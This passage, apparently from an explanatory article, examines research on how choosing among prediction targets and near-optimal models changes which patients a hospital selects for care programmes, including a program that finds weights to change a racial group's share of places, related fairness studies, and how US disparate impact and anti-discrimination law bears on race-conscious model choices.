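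The levelling off also applies only to the range of tolerances tested. The researchers explain it by saying that, beyond some tolerance, the near-optimal set already contains, for each patient whose selection can change, a model that changes it. But a much larger tolerance would admit a model that predicts the same average for everyone, and a slightly larger one would admit a model that reverses the baseline ranking. If the baseline explains 20% of the variation in a target, the reversed ranking is admitted just above a tolerance of 25%. All 40 selected patients could then lose their places to 40 others, so ambiguity would be at least 8%, more than the multi-target figure. Such a model would be useless, but the example shows that which figure is larger depends on the tolerance.

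The choice of features may also have kept the single-target figures low. To save computing time, the experiment used only a few kinds of features, mainly demographics, the previous year's costs and a count of illnesses. In linear regression, more features generally give near-optimal models more ways to change a person's score. With ten times as many features and the same error tolerance, the typical limit on that change would be about three times as large, but the weights would still combine only three targets.

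On the other hand, the figure of nearly 5% may understate how much selection could vary if a hospital allowed a choice of both target and model. With linear regression, each set of weights gives the most accurate model of its own composite target. The count leaves out slightly less accurate models of those targets, and including them could only add flippable patients.

The result is most useful to a hospital that accepts all three targets and wants models nearly as accurate as the best ones. For that hospital, the choice of target could change whether a patient gets a place for more patients than the choice of model could. A single change of weights may not affect all of these patients, just as switching to another near-optimal model may not affect everyone whose place depends on the choice of model. Watson-Daniels's dissertation defines discrepancy for a fixed number of places and a single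 target, but gives no results for it.

### People who are selected under all weights

The same search identifies stable people, who are either selected under every acceptable model or rejected under every one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest reporting the share of places that go to stable people. If this share is low, an organisation may need to think harder about its choice of model or reconsider using one at all. When the researchers selected the top 10% of the 1,000 patients, more than half of the places went to the same patients under all weights. This share grew as the number of places increased. Some growth is inevitable, because every model selects everyone when there are enough places.

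The researchers argue that this stability gives confidence in the decision to prioritise these patients. That is true only if the targets and the way of combining them are acceptable. In the example with two places, Cy is selected under every weighted average. But if the organisation reserved one place for the person with the highest prediction on each target, it would select Ana and Ben instead of Cy.

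A patient who is rejected under all weights could still be in great need of help. All three health targets come from records of care, so a patient who has trouble getting to a doctor may have low predicted costs and few predicted illnesses.

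## Choosing weights to change a group's share of places

Changing the weights can also change how many places go to members of a particular group, such as Black patients. Watson-Daniels and colleagues wrote a third mixed-integer program that finds the smallest and largest group share that any weights can produce. The group share is the fraction of the κ places that goes to members of the group. (The paper calls it the selection rate.)

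Knowing each person's best and worst rank is not enough to work out how far the weights can change a group's share of places, because different people may need different weights to reach their best rank. In the example with four people and two places, Ana and Ben can each get a place, but never under the same weights. Both are flippable, yet a group made up of only these two always gets exactly one place.

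### Finding the smallest and largest share

The program applies one set of weights to everyone. For each group member i and every rival j, it has the same indicator as before, I(j>i), which is 1 if the rival ranks higher. The member's rank is then rᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ I(j>i). A new variable Tᵢ has to be 1 if the member gets a place and 0 if not. Two constraints ensure this, where n is the number of people in the sample:

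- κ − (rᵢ − 1) ≤ κTᵢ
- rᵢ − κ ≤ (n − κ)(1 − Tᵢ)

Suppose there are 30 places and 1,000 people. For a group member in 20th position, the left side of the upper constraint is 11, so Tᵢ must be 1. For a member in 50th position, the left side of the lower constraint is 20, so Tᵢ must be 0. The program minimises or maximises the sum of the Tᵢ, and dividing the result by κ gives the group's smallest or largest share of places. A group of 120 people would need about 240,000 indicators, while finding one person's rank needs about 2,000.

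When two group members tie, the program has to use the same indicators for the pair to work out both their ranks. Otherwise Ana and Ben, who tie when the weights are equal, could each count as ahead of the other, and both would get the one place that Cy leaves free.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure group share instead of error rates because an error rate requires an agreed target. If a hospital selects a patient who turns out to have high costs but few chronic conditions, the selection is correct when the target is costs but a false positive when the target is chronic conditions. When the right target is in doubt, it is unclear how to weigh a high false positive rate on one target against a low rate on another. Watson-Daniels adds in her dissertation that error rates describe a model's performance and only indirectly describe who receives the resource. A model could find the same proportion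 of ill patients in two groups and still select the groups at different rates.

### Testing the weights on new people

The weights that give a group the largest share in one sample may partly reflect chance features of that sample. The workflow therefore uses three separate sets of data:

1. Train one model for each target on the training data.
2. Use the models to predict every target for the people in the tuning data.
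3. Run the program on these predictions to find the weights.
4. Predict every target for the held-out people, and combine the predictions with those weights.
5. Rank the held-out people by the combined score and calculate the group share.

Steps 3 and 5 require each person's group membership, but scoring a new patient requires it only if one of the models uses it as an input.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues followed this workflow with the artificial patient records from the 2019 study and selected the top 3% of patients. As in that study, the three single-target models differed little in the share of each outcome they captured (less than 5 percentage points) but more in the share of Black patients (over 10 points). The weights that maximised the Black share were 0.05 on total costs, 0 on avoidable costs and 0.95 on chronic conditions.

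Judging by the weights, this score probably ranks patients almost the same way as the chronic conditions model, so mixing may have added very little. The researchers show the Black share under each model only as bars in a chart, and they give no figure for the gain over predicting chronic conditions alone. If the predictions for costs and conditions have equal standard deviations and are not negatively correlated, the combined score has a correlation of more than 0.998 with predicted conditions. A patient who is 0.1 standard deviations behind another on predicted conditions would have to be more than 1.9 standard deviations ahead on predicted costs to rank higher, which might happen for a few patients with extreme predicted costs.

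The weight of 0.05 may not mean that including costs helps. The program maximises a count of people, which usually stays the same over a range of weights, and it returns only one set of weights from that range. Putting all the weight on chronic conditions might give the same count.

The researchers call this a "best of both worlds" solution because the hospital gets a more equitable ranking and keeps separate models that are useful for purposes such as budgeting. However, a hospital could get both benefits without mixing the models, by using the costs model to budget and the chronic conditions model to rank patients.

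### When averaging helps a group

To find out when mixing targets has a larger effect on a group's share of places, Watson-Daniels and colleagues modified the health data so that age was the only feature. They concentrated the protected group in middle age and created two targets. Predictions for the first target favour younger people. The second target depends on a parameter b, and favours younger people when b is negative and older people when b is positive.

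The paper shows the results as curves. A simplified version with explicit formulas behaves in the same way. Let x be age, rescaled so that −1 is the youngest, 0 is the middle and 1 is the oldest. Let the predictions be

ŷ₁ = −x² − 2x and ŷ₂ = −x² + 2bx

With weight α on ŷ₁ and 1 − α on ŷ₂, the combined score is highest at age (1 − α)b − α, and people closest to that age get the places. Changing α can move this peak anywhere between −1 and b.

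| Value of b | Result in the paper | Peak in the simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | No model peaks in middle age | At best −0.5, with all the weight on ŷ₂ |
| −0.2 | The best weights ignore ŷ₁ and use ŷ₂ | At best −0.2, with all the weight on ŷ₂ |
| 0.5 | Neither target favours the group, but their average does | Exactly 0, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 |

When b is −0.5, both targets favour people younger than the group, so averaging them cannot correct the error. When b is −0.2, one target is already close to the best choice. Mixing helps when b is 0.5 because one target favours people who are too young and the other favours people who are too old. The curved shape of the predictions also matters, because if both were straight lines in age, every average would be a straight line too, and the places would always go to the youngest or the oldest.

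The health care result most resembles the case where b is −0.2. Predicting chronic conditions already gave Black patients a much larger share of places than predicting costs did, and the best weights on the other targets were close to zero.

### Searching among models of one target

The 2023 paper's conclusion says that both methods narrow racial disparities, including the one that varies the model of a single target. But the paper reports no experiment that measures a group's share across near-optimal models of one target. It compared the two methods by counting flippable people, and as the example of Ana and Ben shows, people can be flippable without any change in their group's share.

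Other researchers have since tested how far the choice among near-optimal models can reduce group differences. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat a model as any list of yes-or-no decisions about the people in a dataset. They start from the most accurate list and calculate how much accuracy would be lost by reversing each decision. Reversing the decision for someone with a 55% chance of the outcome lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10, compared with 0.90 for someone with a 95% chance. To equalise the rate of positive decisions between two groups, their algorithm reverses the least certain positive decisions in the favoured group and the least certain negative ones in the other.

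In the German Credit and Heritage Health datasets, this removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the Adult dataset, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models the researchers drew at random from the near-optimal set had much larger gaps. Picking the fairest of 40 random models could cut the gap in the German data by 46% at a tolerance of two points, but random draws from the full set did little to reduce it in the health data. A developer who chooses a near-optimal model without looking at group differences is therefore unlikely to get one of the fairest.

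These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve with an ordinary model. The algorithm can reverse any individual decision and uses group membership to choose which ones to reverse, whereas an index model applies the same weights to everyone. With three targets, the developer of an index model can adjust only two numbers. Dai and colleagues also do not fix the number of places.

Random retraining has no obvious stopping point, because the next model might always be fairer. This matters in the United States, where a firm can be held liable for failing to adopt an equally effective policy that does less harm to a protected group. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose that a firm stop when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost. Suppose training a model costs $5,000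 and the firm values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $100,000. It should stop once the expected reduction from another model falls below 0.05 points. The firm cannot know this expected reduction exactly, so the paper's algorithm calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability.

In their tests on credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. This is good evidence that a firm can stop random retraining early, but much weaker evidence that no fairer model exists, because Dai and colleagues found much larger gains by searching deliberately. A hospital could retrain a cost-prediction model 60 times and show that further retraining was pointless without ever trying to predict chronic conditions, the target that nearly doubled the Black share in the 2019 study. Hays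 and colleagues suggest that a firm that has done enough retraining should work on other parts of model development, which could include the choice of target.

### Whether a larger share reflects greater need

The program would find weights that favour any group, whether or not its members were sicker, so a larger group share does not show that a target is a better measure of need. In the age simulation, nothing suggests that middle-aged patients need more care.

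There can be a case for giving a group more places even when its share of places already exceeds its share of the population. In the 2019 study, about 12% of the patients were Black, but Black patients made up 14.1% of those the costs model selected. If the test group had the same racial mix, the model selected about 3.5% of Black patients and 2.9% of White patients. Hays and colleagues measure disadvantage by the difference between the groups' selection rates, and by that measure Black patients had no disadvantage to correct. The case for a larger Black share rested on the finding that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

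Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain why ordinary accuracy tests also leave this question open. They divide model building into choosing a recorded outcome to stand for the thing of interest (measurement) and predicting that outcome (prediction). Held-out data can show how well a model predicts the recorded outcome, but not how well that outcome measures need, because nobody has recorded need. Past decisions can also distort the records. For example, enrolling patients in a treatment programme may raise their costs while improving their health.

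Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks on a proxy. One is to train a model on one outcome and test it on others that experts consider relevant. Another is to consider what concerns would remain if a model could predict the proxy perfectly. For example, a perfect forecast of costs would still have the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Alexandra Chouldechova, a co-author of the 2023 paper on targets, had proposed this thought experiment with other colleagues.

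Watson-Daniels and colleagues partly checked their weighted score against other outcomes and report that it captures a reasonable share of costs and illnesses. But agreement between outcomes is limited evidence when all of them come from records of care.

Watson-Daniels and co-authors can answer part of this objection, since they say they aim to show how much group shares can vary. If a hospital has good independent reasons to accept all three targets, it can use the range of possible shares to see how much its choice among them matters, but it cannot use that range to justify accepting them.

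### Choosing weights by race under US law

A hospital that chooses weights to raise Black patients' share of places also faces a legal question. US law has long recognised "disparate impact" claims in areas such as employment and housing. These claims challenge practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Even if an employer justifies its practice, a worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

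*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives will almost always exist, because many models perform equally well. It interprets "equally effective" as equal performance on whatever the original model was trained to optimise. A model with a different target would usually fail that test, since a model trained to predict chronic conditions predicts costs less well than one trained to predict costs. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that the definition cannot be purely quantitative and must rely on a standard of "reasonableness". Under such a standard, someone could argue that the hospital's real purpose is to find patients who need care, and that a chronic conditions model serves that purpose at least as well as a costs model.

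The legal risk in acting on this is growing. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system that produces racial disparities from a person who chooses among models to reduce them. Only the person takes race into account, and the Supreme Court's increasingly "colorblind" reading of the Constitution threatens that kind of choice. Running the group share program to maximise the number of Black patients is clearly such a choice.

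In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the strict position that even neutral actions count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. One of its examples is a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better than others. The opinion is the executive branch's view of employment law, not a court ruling.

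Hospitals that receive federal money fall under a different statute, Title VI, but the Office of Legal Counsel reads it as applying the same constitutional standard. The Supreme Court ended private disparate impact suits under Title VI in 2001, and the Justice Department withdrew the disparate impact provision of its Title VI rules in December 2025. Hospitals therefore face less pressure under Title VI to correct an unintended racial disparity, and they could face a claim if they make a correction that aims at racial balance.

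Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for the use of variables that correlate closely with race. *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions* calls it an open question whether neutral criteria that a university adopts to increase diversity count as race-neutral, and argues that at least some should. Both papers respond to the 2023 Supreme Court ruling that ended race-conscious university admissions.

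The hospital's reasons for choosing its weights could therefore matter as much as the weights. If it ranks patients by chronic conditions because they measure health more directly than costs do, it has a justification that does not depend on race. But if it chooses weights to maximise Black patients' share of places, its records will show a racial purpose, even if the ranking is almost the same.
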